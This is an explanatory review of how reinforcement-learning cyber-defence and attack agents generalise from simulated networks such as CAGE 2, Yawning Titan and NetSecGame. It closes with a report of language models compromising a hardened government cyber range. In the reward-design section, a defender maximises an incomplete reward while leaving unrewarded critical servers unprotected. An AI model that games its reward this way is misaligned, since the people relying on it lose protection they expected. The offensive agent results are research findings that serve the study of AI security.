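Combining real and simulated data can produce large gains on physical robots. *Physical AI* describes a study that trained policies on real demonstrations and simulated data, some of which came from approximate copies of the real tasks. Average success on six real tasks with a robot arm and a humanoid rose from 45% to 83%. The policies had also learned from the real tasks, so this was not transfer from simulation alone.

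In navigation, Chua and colleagues cite a 2026 system called OpenFrontier, which succeeded in 7 of 10 trials on a Spot robot. Their own search system succeeded in 30 of 66 real trials, or 45.5%, compared with 53.9% in simulation. With so few trials, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 34% to 57%, which includes the simulated rate. The real tests also used different rooms and objects, so the 8.4-point difference is not a precise measure of the sim-to-real gap. Their system combines vision models with a conventional route planner, and the paper describes no reinforcement learning.

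In 15 of the 36 failed trials, the robot mistook another object for its target, and in 14 it ran out of time. It entered an off-limits area in five, and in the other two an operator stopped it as it tried to walk through glass. The real camera had a usable range of 3 metres, against 5 metres in simulation, and Chua and colleagues had to lower the confidence thresholds of their vision models because motion blur was hiding large objects. A designer could also vary blur and camera range in the simulator, including shorter ranges. Reproducing the problem with glass would require a better model of the sensors, because varying friction or lighting can't make a simulated wall invisible to a depth camera.

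## What happens to cyber-defence agents on networks they have not seen?

An agent that defends a computer network has to detect intruders, remove them and keep the network running. Training it on a working network would be risky, and somebody would have to keep attacking the network while the agent learned. *Beyond CAGE* (Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, 2022) compares two alternatives, emulation and simulation. Emulation runs real software on virtual machines, which is realistic but slow. Episodes in one small emulated network took 20 to 30 minutes each, so a million of them in sequence would take at least 38 years. A simulator only models how the software behaves, so it runs much faster, but the agent's skill depends on how closely the model matches the network the agent will protect.

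A cyber range is a simulated or emulated network built for training and testing attackers and defenders. Much of the evidence about generalisation comes from a single simulated range.

### CybORG and the CAGE 2 challenge

CybORG, the Cyber Operations Research Gym, is an open-source simulator in which programs attack and defend a network. The CAGE challenges, a series of public competitions, are based on it. Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group accepted entries for the second challenge, CAGE 2, from April to July 2022. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes the rules of CAGE 2.

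The network supports an imaginary factory and has 13 hosts, or computers, in three subnets. The user subnet has five hosts. The enterprise subnet has three servers and the machine the defender works from. The operational subnet has three hosts and the server that keeps the factory running.

The attacker, or red agent, begins each episode in control of one user host, which the defender, or blue agent, cannot take back. To spread, red has to find other hosts, find out which services they run, exploit a weakness in one of those services, and then gain root access, which is full control of the machine. Its aim is to reach the operational server and disrupt it. The challenge has three red agents, all of which follow scripts:

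- B-line knows the layout of the network and takes the shortest route to the operational server.
- Meander has no map and tries to take over every host in one subnet before moving to the next.
- Sleep does nothing, which tests whether the defender leaves a healthy network alone.

Blue chooses one action per step. It can do nothing or monitor the whole network. It can also analyse a single host, remove malicious software from it, restore it from a clean copy, or set up one of eight decoy services on it to delay the attacker. That makes 2 general actions and 11 for each of the 13 hosts, or 145 in total. Removal fails if red already has root access. Restoring the host still works, but it interrupts the host's service.

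The reward for each step is

reward = −0.1 × (hosts − 1) − servers − restore − 10 × impact

Here "hosts" and "servers" count the ordinary hosts and the servers on which red has root access. "Restore" is 1 if blue restored a machine, and "impact" is 1 if red disrupted the operational server. The formula subtracts 1 from "hosts" because red always holds one machine. If red has root access to that machine, two other hosts and one server, blue loses 0.1 × 2 + 1 = 1.2 points in that step. The best possible score is 0, which requires red to gain nothing and blue never to restore a machine.

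The organisers ran each entry for 1,000 episodes against each attacker at lengths of 30, 50 and 100 steps, and added up the average scores. A defender that did nothing scored −3,112, a random one −2,016, the organisers' example PPO agent −95, and the winning entry −54.6.

### Four bits for each host

A CAGE 2 defender receives 52 bits at each step, four for each host and always in the same order. Each host's four bits show whether the attacker has scanned or exploited it and what level of access the attacker seems to have. They do not include the host's operating system or services.

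A good defender needs those facts, because a decoy works only on a suitable host. *CybORG++* (Emerson, Bates and colleagues, 2024) lists the decoys that each machine accepts. The server Enterprise0 runs Linux and accepts four, including imitations of the web servers Apache and Tomcat. Enterprise1 runs Windows and accepts only Femitter, an imitation file server. These facts never change during training, so a policy can learn to put Femitter on whichever host occupies Enterprise1's place in the list. This rule earns as much reward as one about Windows servers in general. A CAGE 2 defender has no input from which it could learn the general rule, whereas the CoinRun agents could see the coin they ran past.

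The format also ties the policy to one network size. A fourteenth host would need four more input bits and 11 more actions, but the trained neural network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) notes that many defenders would need retraining if a network's size or layout changed, as both do in real organisations.

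### Swapped hosts and extra attack paths

Wolk and colleagues entered six PPO-based defenders in CAGE 2. The best of the six, Multi-Ensemble, came second in the competition. It combined five groups of PPO models that voted on each action. The researchers then tested all six defenders on three altered networks without further training.

In one network, four user hosts swapped names, which changed their operating systems and services and the order in which the red agent discovered other machines. In another, two enterprise servers swapped names, but the attack path stayed the same. The last network kept every host unchanged but added routes. Two user hosts had originally led to one enterprise server and two to another, and with the new routes all four led to both.

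The table gives total scores for four of the defenders. Transfer Learning was trained on a sequence of different attackers and episode lengths, Tuned PPO is a single model, and HPPO chooses an action first and then a host.

| Defender | Original network | User hosts swapped | Enterprise servers swapped | Attack paths added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Ensemble | −57.1 | −166.2 | −172.3 | −71.2 |
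| Transfer Learning | −69.9 | −131.9 | −132.4 | −87.6 |
| Tuned PPO | −73.4 | −95.2 | −165.6 | −74.3 |
| HPPO | −120.2 | −176.9 | −255.6 | −117.4 |

The figure of −166.2 may be a misprint, because the six scores that should add up to it come to −140.9. Either total is more than twice as bad as the original.

The two swapped networks are the original with some labels exchanged, so they should be no harder to defend. Wolk and colleagues expected a defender trained on them to do as well as one trained on the original, but did not train one. They tested a simple rule-based defender that uses only the restore action, and its scores stayed within a few percentage points of the original. It applies the same rule to every host, so exchanging names makes little difference to it. This is weak evidence that the swapped networks are no harder for a skilled defender, because the rule-based defender scored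 −824 even on the original network, far worse than the trained defenders scored after any of the changes.

Wolk and colleagues attribute the losses after the server swap mainly to decoys that no longer suited their hosts. In games of 100 steps, Multi-Ensemble's score fell from −11.5 to −56.3 against B-line and from −19.5 to −45.1 against Meander. Swapping the user hosts lowered the score by a similar amount against B-line but by much less against Meander, which takes over all the user hosts anyway before moving on. For the same reason, adding attack paths made no difference against Meander. B-line could now vary its route, and Multi-Ensemble's score against it fell to −19.4.

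Wolk and colleagues consider the host swaps the less realistic test, because an organisation usually knows basic facts about its own machines and can put them in the simulator, but may well overlook some of the routes between them. On this view, the drop from −57.1 to −71.2 is a better guide to deployment than the larger drops. That is reasonable for a defender trained on a copy of the network it will protect, although Wolk and colleagues acknowledge that even sophisticated organisations struggle to keep track of their equipment. If the defender moves to another organisation's network, few hosts will be where it learned to expect them, so the host swaps are a mild test of that move.

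### Unfamiliar attackers

A defender can also fail on the network it trained on if the attacker behaves differently. The Meander attacker normally doesn't attack a host again after exploiting it, even if the defender has since removed it from that host. Wolk and colleagues lifted this restriction to create RandomMeander, which wastes turns on hosts it already controls but also returns to those it has lost.

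RandomMeander is a less efficient attacker than Meander. In 100-step games, a defender that did nothing lost 972 points to Meander and 794 to RandomMeander, and the restore-only defender also did better against RandomMeander. But five of the six trained defenders did worse. Multi-Ensemble fell from −19.5 to −26.8 and Tuned PPO from −22.8 to −37.5. HPPO improved from −57.9 to −42.1 but was still the weakest of the six. RandomMeander was the easier opponent, so difficulty cannot explain the drop. The trained defenders had probably adapted to the order in which Meander attacks, and had never faced an attacker that came back.

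The first CAGE challenge had already produced stronger evidence of this kind of specialisation. Foley, Hicks and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning*, trained one defender against B-line and another against Meander. The B-line specialist scored −10.8 against B-line and −61.1 against Meander, while the Meander specialist scored −7.1 against Meander and −38.5 against B-line. A controller that learned to choose between the two defenders at each step scored −11.0 against B-line and −5.8 against Meander, and won the challenge.

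Kiely and colleagues found that hierarchical defenders of this kind were also the most effective in CAGE 2. But the entries in both competitions faced attackers that were available during training. A controller that recognises two familiar attackers perfectly may still have no suitable specialist for a third.

### Faults in the simulator

CAGE 2 also contained programming errors. Emerson and colleagues found that it treated one decoy as another, that some hosts were immune to attacks that should have worked on them, and that only certain types of exploit reliably triggered the penalty for a compromised host. On some hosts, the defender's observations often did not show attacks. A defender trained under these rules could learn to ignore an attack because the simulator did not penalise it, much as the navigation agents in Habitat learned to slide along walls.

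Emerson and colleagues released a corrected version of CAGE 2 and a simplified one called MiniCAGE, which runs up to about 950 times faster when it simulates many games in parallel. To check that the simplification had not changed the game, they played three scripted defenders against two attackers in both simulators, for 500 episodes per pair. The average scores from the two simulators had a correlation of 1.00. This is good evidence that MiniCAGE reproduces CAGE 2 for those strategies, but a trained defender may reach situations that none of the scripts do. The comparison also doesn't test how closely either simulator resembles a real network.

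Unrealistic simulators are a problem well beyond CAGE 2. *SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 that apply deep reinforcement learning to security. Two reviewers assessed each paper and judged the environment contrived or overly simple in 12 and partly so in another 15, together 40.9% of the total. Only seven of the papers concern autonomous network defence. Many of the others deal with malware, intrusion detection or web security, so the percentage describes deep reinforcement learning in security generally.

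McFadden and colleagues also measured the effect of training in a simple environment. They trained agents to find SQL injection flaws, which let an attacker send commands to a database through a website. Agents trained only on sites that did not filter their input found 88.7% of the flaws in such sites, but only 29.8% in sites that did. Agents trained on both kinds found 41.1% of the flaws in filtered sites, though the 95% confidence intervals for 29.8% and 41.1% overlap. Most of the drop therefore came from filtered sites being harder, and a smaller, less certain part came from narrow training. A researcher who tested only on unfiltered sites would still have greatly overestimated how well the agents perform on filtered ones.

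### Who moves first?

Real attackers and defenders act at the same time, but a simulator that runs in steps has to put their actions in some order. McFadden and colleagues trained defenders in MiniCAGE with the defender moving first, the attacker moving first, or a random order, and tested each defender under all three conditions.

| Order in training | Tested with blue first | Tested with red first | Tested with random order |
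|---|---|---|---|
| Blue first | −17.2 | −72.7 | −45.5 |
| Red first | −21.0 | −15.8 | −18.3 |
| Random | −19.9 | −28.4 | −24.6 |

The defender trained to move first lost more than four times as many points when it moved second, even though the network, the attacker and the available actions were the same. The defender trained to move second performed well in either order.

McFadden and colleagues do not explain the difference, but it may come from how recent the defender's information is. If the observation arrives at the end of each step, a defender that moves first always knows about red's latest move, while one that moves second has to act before seeing it. Training with red moving first would then teach the defender to take precautions, which still work when its information is more recent. A defender trained to move first would instead learn to react to what it has just seen, and its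 reactions would come too late if the order were reversed.

In the random-order test, the defender trained in red-first order scored −18.3, better than the −24.6 of the defender trained in random order, and their confidence intervals do not overlap. Random-order training did protect against the worst outcome, but training in the more demanding red-first order worked better.

McFadden and colleagues describe blue-first, in which the defender acts before the attacker, as the original order, but *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) describes red-first as the standard in CAGE 2. Scores from two papers may not be comparable unless both state the order they used.

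### Training against more than one attacker

McFadden and colleagues then kept the order fixed, with blue first, and varied the attacker.

| Attacker in training | Tested on B-line | Tested on Meander | Tested on a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-line | −19.0 | −104.1 | −61.4 |
| Meander | −79.0 | −61.0 | −70.2 |
| Mixture | −40.2 | −79.2 | −60.2 |

The B-line specialist, a defender trained only against the B-line attacker, scored −19.0 against that attacker but −104.1 against the other one. Training against both attackers avoided the worst results of the two specialists, but it did not clearly improve the average. On mixed tests, the defender trained against both scored −60.2 (95% confidence interval −65.8 to −54.7), while the B-line specialist scored −61.4 (−70.5 to −52.3).

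Training against both attackers mainly reduced losses against one and increased them against the other. Against B-line, the defender trained on both lost twice as many points as the specialist. This defender resembles the robot that pushed a crate with the same compromise force on two different floors. Foley and colleagues' controller did better by identifying the attacker and changing its response, but it played an earlier version of the game, so the scores are not directly comparable.

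### How rewards shape a defender's behaviour

A defender's behaviour also depends on the relative sizes of the penalties in its reward function. In CAGE 2, one disruption of the operational server carries the same penalty as restoring ten machines, or as 100 steps in which red holds one extra user host. The designers had to choose such ratios, and a trained defender will act on them whether or not a real organisation would agree with them.

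Bates and colleagues compared engineered rewards of this kind with much simpler ones. They used MiniCAGE and Yawning Titan, a more abstract simulator in which they varied the network from 2 to 50 hosts. Because agents with different rewards have scores on different scales, they measured the number of compromised hosts instead. They took the larger of two counts, one partway through each step and one at its end:

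score = max(compromised during the step, compromised at the end)

The end-of-step count alone would leave out a host that red captured and blue recovered within the same step. Lower scores are better. The table gives the average over 25 training runs for each setting. For MiniCAGE, it also gives the average over the worst 5% of results.

| Reward | Yawning Titan, average | MiniCAGE, average | MiniCAGE, worst 5% |
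|---|---|---|---|
| +1 when the network is secure | 2.69 | 1.29 | 3.11 |
| +1 when secure, −1 for the worst outcome | 2.00 | 1.35 | 2.93 |
| −1 for the worst outcome only | 10.29 | 2.77 | 3.64 |
| Engineered reward | 6.21 | 1.41 | 2.02 |

The worst outcome in Yawning Titan was the loss of every host, and in MiniCAGE it was disruption of the operational server. Punishing only the worst outcome worked badly, probably because a defender that learns to avoid it then gets no signal to help it improve. Rewarding a secure network worked well, partly because every episode starts with the network secure or nearly secure, so even an untrained defender earns some reward.

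Bates and colleagues recommend simple rewards by default. The evidence for this is strong in Yawning Titan but less clear in MiniCAGE, where the average result improved only from 1.41 to 1.29 and the worst 5% of results were worse. With the simplest reward, the attacker gained root access on enterprise hosts 1.3 times per episode, compared with 21.8 under the standard reward, but disrupted the operational server 0.28 times per episode, compared with 0.03.

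The penalties probably explain this difference. The standard reward deducts 10 points for each disruption. The simplest reward withholds one point whether red has captured one office computer or stopped the factory, so it gives the defender no special reason to protect the operational server. An organisation that could not tolerate a stoppage might reasonably prefer the standard reward, despite the extra intrusions elsewhere.

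A reward can also omit something important. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, added three critical servers to a 16-host version of CAGE 2 but left them out of the reward. A PPO defender earned the highest reward of all the defenders tested but did not protect these servers. It scored 0.61 on a weighted measure of damage to them, the same as a defender that only monitored the network.

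Adding a bonus for protecting all three servers reduced the damage to 0.01, but on a network of 61 hosts the same bonus left the damage unchanged at 0.61. Mujtaba and colleagues trained new agents for each size of network, so these agents failed to learn on the larger network rather than failing to transfer to it. They suggest that as the number of possible actions grew from 178 to 673, the agents earned the bonus too rarely to learn from it.

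They also tried leaving the trained policy unchanged and overriding it during use. When the defender detects an attack on a critical server, it switches to a second policy that favours actions protecting those servers. On the 61-host network, this reduced the damage to 0.08 without retraining, but the ordinary reward fell from −2,358 to −17,074. On the 16-host network, against an unfamiliar attacker that went straight for the critical servers, the damage fell from 0.63 to 0.13 and the reward fell much less, from −296 to −375. The method requires the designer to specify in advance which servers matter, information that the original reward lacked.

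### Building better training environments

*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) reports advice on designing these environments from 25 specialists from universities, companies and government, who met online in November 2025. It divides the sim-to-real gap into a virtualisation gap and a modelling gap. The virtualisation gap covers differences between the simulated and real networks, including their users and attackers. The modelling gap arises when the designer turns the network into a reinforcement-learning problem, with observations, actions, time steps and rewards. The host swaps expose a weakness in the observations, so running the same defender on real software would not remove that weakness.

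The experiments above support several of their recommendations. Attackers should vary, switch strategies and, where possible, learn alongside the defender. Designers should avoid fixed turns or at least test how much a policy depends on them. Rewards should be simple and reflect the purpose of the defence, and researchers should report which hosts the attacker captured as well as the total reward. The last recommendation has the clearest support, because in the study by Bates and colleagues the average number of compromised hosts did not show a ninefold difference in disruptions of the operational server.

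Hicks and colleagues base their other recommendations more on experience. They warn against "magic" observations, which come directly from the simulator's internal state. That state always records whether a host is compromised, but a real defender has to infer this from logs and alerts that may be late or wrong. They recommend following the example of Cyberwheel, an environment that builds its observations from existing detection tools. They also want simulated users to produce realistic traffic, since a defender trained without them may learn to stop attacks by blocking legitimate work. Finally, they recommend that actions take different amounts of time, as scanning a machine and rebuilding it do in practice.

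Making a simulator more realistic slows training and makes the problem harder to learn, so Hicks and colleagues advise starting with the smallest simulated network that preserves the essential decisions. Designers can then compare its behaviour with that of an emulated or real network and add detail gradually. A British defence programme moved a defender agent from a simulator called PrimAITE to a system of virtual machines and physical hardware. Hicks and colleagues cite a report of some success, which required considerable engineering work.

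One proposal for networks whose layout changes is to describe each host by its own features and process these descriptions with a graph or attention-based neural network. How the agent treats a host would then no longer depend on the host's position in the list of hosts.

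## What helps cyber agents transfer to new networks?

The defenders in CAGE 2 did worse when hosts swapped places, because their policies treated each host according to its position in a list. These policies could not have run on a network with one more host. Researchers have tried to solve both problems by changing what the agent receives as input, how its neural network processes that input, and how many computer networks it trains on.

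### Why a fixed-size policy cannot grow

Most of these defenders use a multilayer perceptron (MLP), in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. The first layer calculates

h = Wx + b

where x is the list of observations, W is a matrix of learned weights and b is a list of learned constants. In CAGE 2, W has 52 columns, one for each entry in x. A fourteenth host lengthens x, so the product Wx is undefined. An engineer could add columns to W, but training has not set the weights in them. The output layer has the same problem with actions on the new host.

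An engineer can avoid the mismatch by padding, which means training a policy with slots for, say, 50 hosts and filling the unused slots with zeros. Symes Thompson, Mavroudis and colleagues (2024), in *Entity-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, expect this to work badly, because the same slot may hold a web server in one network and a laptop in another. An MLP has separate weights for each slot, so it has to learn how to respond to a compromised laptop again for every slot where one might appear.

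Renaming the hosts should not change a good decision. If the database server needs restoring, it still needs restoring after an administrator gives it a new address. Let P be any reordering of the hosts, and let π(x) be the list of scores that a policy gives them. The policy should satisfy

π(Px) = Pπ(x)

so that reordering the hosts reorders their scores in the same way. This property is called permutation equivariance. An MLP can learn it approximately from many reordered examples, but nothing in its structure guarantees it. Addresses sometimes do carry information, for instance if a company keeps all its servers in one range, but another company may use a different range.

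### One rule for three hosts

Suppose that three hosts are linked in a line, A–B–C. An attacker controls A and can spread only along the links. The defender can strengthen one clean host. It knows each host's vulnerability v, between 0 and 1, and whether the host is compromised (c = 1) or clean (c = 0). It scores each clean host i by a single rule:

score(i) = vᵢ + the sum of cⱼ over the other hosts j that the rule considers

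An entity-based policy treats the network as a collection of separate entities, here hosts, and in its simplest form ignores the links between them. The sum in each host's score then covers every other host. If B and C both have a vulnerability of 0.5, both score 1.5, and the defender cannot use the scores to choose between them. In a graph neural network, the sum covers only the hosts linked to the one being scored. B then scores 1.5 and C scores 0.5, so the defender strengthens B, the only host the attacker can reach next.

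If B and C swap names, their scores swap too. The rule also works without new weights if a fourth host, D, which has a vulnerability of 0.6, joins the network next to C.

| Clean host | Vulnerability | Score using all hosts | Score using linked hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

The rule that ignores links now picks D, which the attacker cannot yet reach, while the rule that uses them still picks B.

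Real policies learn a more flexible rule of the same kind. Sandoval, Mavroudis and colleagues (2025), in *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence*, use a graph attention network, which updates the list of numbers x_u that describes host u:

new x_u = α_uu W_s x_u + Σ α_uv W_t x_v, summed over the hosts v linked to u

The weight matrices W_s and W_t are the same for every host. The attention weights α depend on a learned comparison of the hosts' features and add up to 1 for each host u. A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, does something similar but sums over all the hosts. A second graph layer brings in information from two links away, so C's description would reflect the attack on A. Finally, the same output rule converts each host's description into scores for the actions on that host.

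### Training on 10 hosts and defending 40

Symes Thompson and colleagues trained an entity-based transformer and an MLP to defend networks of 10, 20 and 40 hosts in the simulator Yawning Titan. The defender sees each host's vulnerability and whether it is compromised, and can either restore a host or make it less vulnerable. The reward at each step is the share of clean hosts, so the maximum return over 100 steps is 100.

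In one set of training runs, the network stayed the same except for the attacker's entry point. The transformer and the MLP both learned well, although the MLP's return levelled off slightly lower. In the other set, every episode had a new random network. The transformer did about as well as before, but the MLP did poorly at all three sizes. The two policies used different software and learning rates, so small differences between them mean little. The MLP's drop in performance from fixed to changing networks is better evidence that it depends on the positions of hosts.

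The researchers then tested one transformer trained at each size on 1,000 random networks of every size, with no further training. The table gives the average return, followed in brackets by the average number of compromised hosts it implies.

| Hosts in training | Tested on 10 hosts | Tested on 20 hosts | Tested on 40 hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.8 (0.62) | 96.3 (0.74) | 97.6 (0.96) |
| 20 | 93.8 (0.62) | 96.2 (0.75) | 95.5 (1.80) |
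| 40 | 92.8 (0.72) | 96.3 (0.75) | 97.6 (0.96) |

Returns rise with network size partly because one compromised host is 10% of a 10-host network but only 2.5% of a 40-host one, so agents are best compared on networks of the same size. On 40 hosts, the agent trained on 10 hosts did as well as the agent trained on 40. The agent trained on 20 scored only two points lower, but that gap corresponds to nearly twice as many compromised hosts. Only one agent was trained at each size, so that result may be an accident of a single training run.

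Averages also hide rare failures. In the paper's table, the agent trained on 40 hosts has a worst score of 16.1 on 10-host networks, compared with 91.0 for the agent trained on 10. The paper's text gives a much smaller spread for the 40-host agent, so it is unclear how badly that agent failed.

The test covers new numbers and arrangements of hosts, but it is weak evidence about whether the policy can use a network's layout, because the policy never receives the links between hosts. The test also uses only one type of host and an attacker that always behaves the same way. The policy is further limited because it chooses the kind of action and the host independently. If it should either restore host A or strengthen host B, and it gives each action and each host a 50% chance, half of its decisions will wrongly strengthen A or restore B.

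### Adding the links between hosts

Sandoval and colleagues gave their defender the links as well. They rebuilt the observations in CAGE 2 as a graph that lists each host's subnet, its number of open ports, and whether it contains malicious files. Each link records the number of open connections. They trained the policy on one version of the network against the Meander attacker, then tested it on versions with user hosts added or removed.

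For comparison, they trained a separate policy on each altered network. The transferred policy had a similar median score to these local policies, and the middle half of its scores covered a similar range. But its lowest scores were lower than theirs on the networks that differed most from the original. These very low scores, which the median does not reflect, came from episodes in which the attacker disrupted the operational server.

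The three subnets and the routes between them stayed the same throughout, so this tested new sizes within a familiar structure. The simulator also produced connections that were missing from its own configuration file. The policy could still run when these appeared, whereas an MLP cannot take in a new link. But Sandoval and colleagues warn that relying on the expected layout may do harm when the real connections differ from it. A defender that ignores links avoids this risk but loses the information that separated B from D in the example above.

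A policy that accepts any number of hosts may still behave differently as the number grows. In Sandoval and colleagues' design, the score for an action that affects the whole network, such as monitoring, is the sum of every host's contribution. If each host contributes 0.2, the score is 2.6 with 13 hosts and 5.2 with 26. Doubling the network could therefore make the defender monitor more often, even if the situation on each host is the same.

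### TERLA and CAGE 4

CAGE 4, the 2024 challenge, divides a larger network among five defenders. Four guard one subnet each, with up to 16 hosts, and the fifth guards three subnets with up to 48 hosts. The number of active hosts changes between episodes, simulated users work on the network, and the alerts include false alarms and miss some attacks.

*Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* introduces TERLA (Topological Extensions for Reinforcement Learning Agents), which allows one PPO policy to guard any of the five segments:

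1. Convert the defender's observation into a graph.
2. Process the graph with two attention layers and add up the hosts' descriptions. The result is always a list of 70 numbers, whatever the size of the network.
3. Let the policy choose one of five actions, such as "re-image the most compromised host".
4. Find that host with a hand-written rule. Hosts with alerts for both malicious processes and malicious connections rank highest, followed by those with only process alerts and then those with only connection alerts. If several hosts tie, take the first in the list.

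The policy always chooses from five actions, whereas the usual action list grows with every host. The table gives average returns over 100 episodes of 500 steps.

| Defenders | Average return |
|---|---|
| No defence | −6,650 |
| PPO with TERLA's changes to rewards and timing only | −6,300 |
| Random actions | −5,150 |
| Five ordinary PPO agents | −2,825 |
| Five separate TERLA agents | −2,773 |
| One TERLA agent used in all five segments | −2,048 |

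The single agent lost 27% fewer points than the ordinary PPO agents. It also acted in 6–7% of steps, while they acted in about a third. Sharing one policy probably helped because the policy could learn from experience in all five segments.

The single agent trained in the same five segments in which it was tested, so this is not evidence of zero-shot transfer. A fairer test would train it in four segments and test it in the fifth. The hand-written rule may also account for much of the success. The changes to rewards and timing did not help by themselves, but the experiment did not include an agent with the rule and without the graph layers. Some CAGE 4 competition entries scored higher than ordinary PPO by using hand-written rules or tracking past observations and actions.

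### Changing only the addresses

Adding a host changes both the size of a network and the difficulty of defending it. *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (Ondřej, Shin and colleagues, 2026) changed only the network addresses. It tested attackers instead of defenders, in a simulator called NetSecGame. An attacker wins if it gets a particular piece of data out of a simulated company network within 100 steps. The network has six variants, all with the same hosts, services and permitted connections. Agents that needed training learned on five of them, and the sixth was used for testing.

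The agents differed greatly in what they received:

- DQN chose actions using 12 hand-designed features, none of which was an address. DDQN, a variant meant to reduce overestimated values, instead used a language-model encoder to turn the whole text of the observation, addresses included, into a list of numbers. It was also the only agent that received a complete list of possible actions in advance.
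- The conceptual agent replaced addresses with roles, such as a host that offers a certain service. Hand-written rules made the translation and removed pointless actions.
- MAML and Reptile are meta-learning methods, which look for initial parameters that a little extra training can adapt to a new task. They used the same 12 features as DQN.
- ReAct is a way of prompting a language model to reason in words before it acts. The model, gpt-oss-120b, received the rules, examples of valid actions and a record of its last ten actions, but had no training in the game. LLM-BERT kept the model's analysis and left the choice of action to smaller models trained on ReAct's records from the five variants.

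| Agent | Further training on the sixth variant | Win rate there |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | None | 6.0% |
| DQN, two versions | None | 2.1% and 3.1% |
| DDQN | None | 0% |
| Reptile | 150 episodes | 2.8% |
| MAML | 150 episodes | 40.0% |
| LLM-BERT | None | 51.6% |
| Conceptual agent | None | 65.5% |
| ReAct | None | 95.1% |

Ondřej and colleagues conclude that agents which depend on addresses fail when the addresses change. The best evidence for this comes from DDQN's encoder. When they encoded the same scenario under four address ranges, the encodings formed four separate clusters, so the policy received different inputs for equivalent situations. The win rates are less clear, because one part of the paper gives DDQN 100% on the training variants and a later part gives it zero on a familiar variant. If the second figure is right, DDQN was already failing before the addresses changed.

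Addresses can't explain DQN's failure, because its inputs contained none. DQN won 25–35% of episodes when it was trained and tested on a single variant. After training on five variants, it won about as rarely on a familiar one as on the new one, according to the paper's analysis of its behaviour. It had probably failed to learn the task from the five variants, rather than learned it and failed to transfer.

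The conceptual agent is better evidence that abstraction helps, since it won nearly two-thirds of episodes without training on the new addresses. But a person chose which facts its rules use, and it trained for 331,000 episodes, compared with 5,000 for DQN. Abstraction also discards distinctions between hosts, so when several fit the same role, the agent usually picks one at random.

MAML did far better than DQN with the same features. It could adapt to the test network, but it also trained for 100,000 episodes, so the comparison does not show how much adapting helped. Reptile trained for as long as MAML and could also adapt, but it did worse than random play. Being able to adapt to a new network is evidently not enough if the initial parameters are poor.

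ReAct had not trained on any of the variants, so the sixth was no newer to it than the others. Its high score shows that a pretrained language model can work out what to do from the current description of the network, whatever the addresses are, but not that training on five networks transferred to a sixth. In 12 of its 13 losses, ReAct reached the limit on invalid actions. LLM-BERT won 52.2% of episodes on a familiar variant and 51.6% on the new one, another example of a tiny gap with a mediocre score.

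The agents also differed in computing power and prior knowledge, and were tested on only one held-out set of addresses. The table therefore compares complete designs under one change and does not establish a general ranking of the underlying methods.

### Random layouts and emulated networks

Giving an agent a new layout in each episode is domain randomisation applied to computer networks. The Yawning Titan results suggest that this works only if the policy's structure lets it learn from varied layouts. The transformer could apply what it learned on random networks to other networks, but the MLP's inputs changed meaning as the layout changed.

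Ondřej and colleagues list two other studies with similar results. Nyberg and Johnson's 2024 defender passes messages between hosts and transferred to variants of CAGE 2, where an MLP needed retraining. King, Bowman and Huang's 2025 graph-based defender scored about four times as much as a baseline on networks of 3 to 10 hosts.

Random layouts do not remove the simulator's own errors, so an agent can still fail on real software. NASimEmu, which Janisch, Pevný and Lisý introduced in 2023, addresses this by combining a simulator with an emulator. Attacking agents train on changing networks in the simulator and can then run on the emulator's virtual machines without changes to the trained policy, because the two systems share an interface. Hicks and colleagues consider NASimEmu an example of good practice because its developers checked the simulator's behaviour against the emulator's.

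In their summary, Ondřej and colleagues report that NASimEmu's agents handled new scenarios and ran in emulation, but give no figure for any loss of performance between simulation and emulation. Researchers could measure this by running the same frozen policy on matching networks in both systems and comparing its win rates. Emulation is fast enough for such a test. At the 20 to 30 minutes per episode mentioned earlier, 100 episodes would take between 33 and 50 hours.

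A shared interface can hide the difficulty of detecting compromised hosts. If the emulator converts raw logs into the same list of compromised hosts that the simulator provides, the policy will transfer well, but only because someone has already solved the detection problem for it. *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Oesch, Austria and colleagues, 2024) recommends, as Hicks and colleagues do, giving defenders alerts from existing security tools. Oesch and colleagues modified CybORG so that each attacker action triggered an alert only with a certain probability, such as 50% for a new user account and 15% for a new process. These probabilities affected how well the defender performed, so a defender trained with unrealistic ones may fail in use. Standardised alerts would also make it easier to move a defender between organisations with similar tools.

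None of the experiments above tested a trained defender on a live network. The British project mentioned earlier came closest, moving a defender from the PrimAITE simulator to a test system called PalisAIDE. Oesch and colleagues wrote in 2024 that autonomous defenders were "still not used in practice". They also described how CASTLE, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, required developers to show their agents working in part of an existing network. Even a successful trial of that kind would cover only one network, and Oesch and colleagues expected that moving the agent to another organisation might still require costly retraining.

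### What does success on a cyber range show?

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that two OpenAI language models had compromised Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range. The range imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The range has strong security controls, and its designers did not build in a route for an attacker to find.

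Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

This result differs from a score in CAGE 2, where defenders practise for thousands of episodes on the network used to test them. The Astra models are general-purpose and did not learn a policy inside Zero Energy, so their success is closer to zero-shot transfer. It is strong evidence that they can plan and carry out a long attack on an unfamiliar network, although the test conditions leave several questions open.

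| Condition in the test | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|
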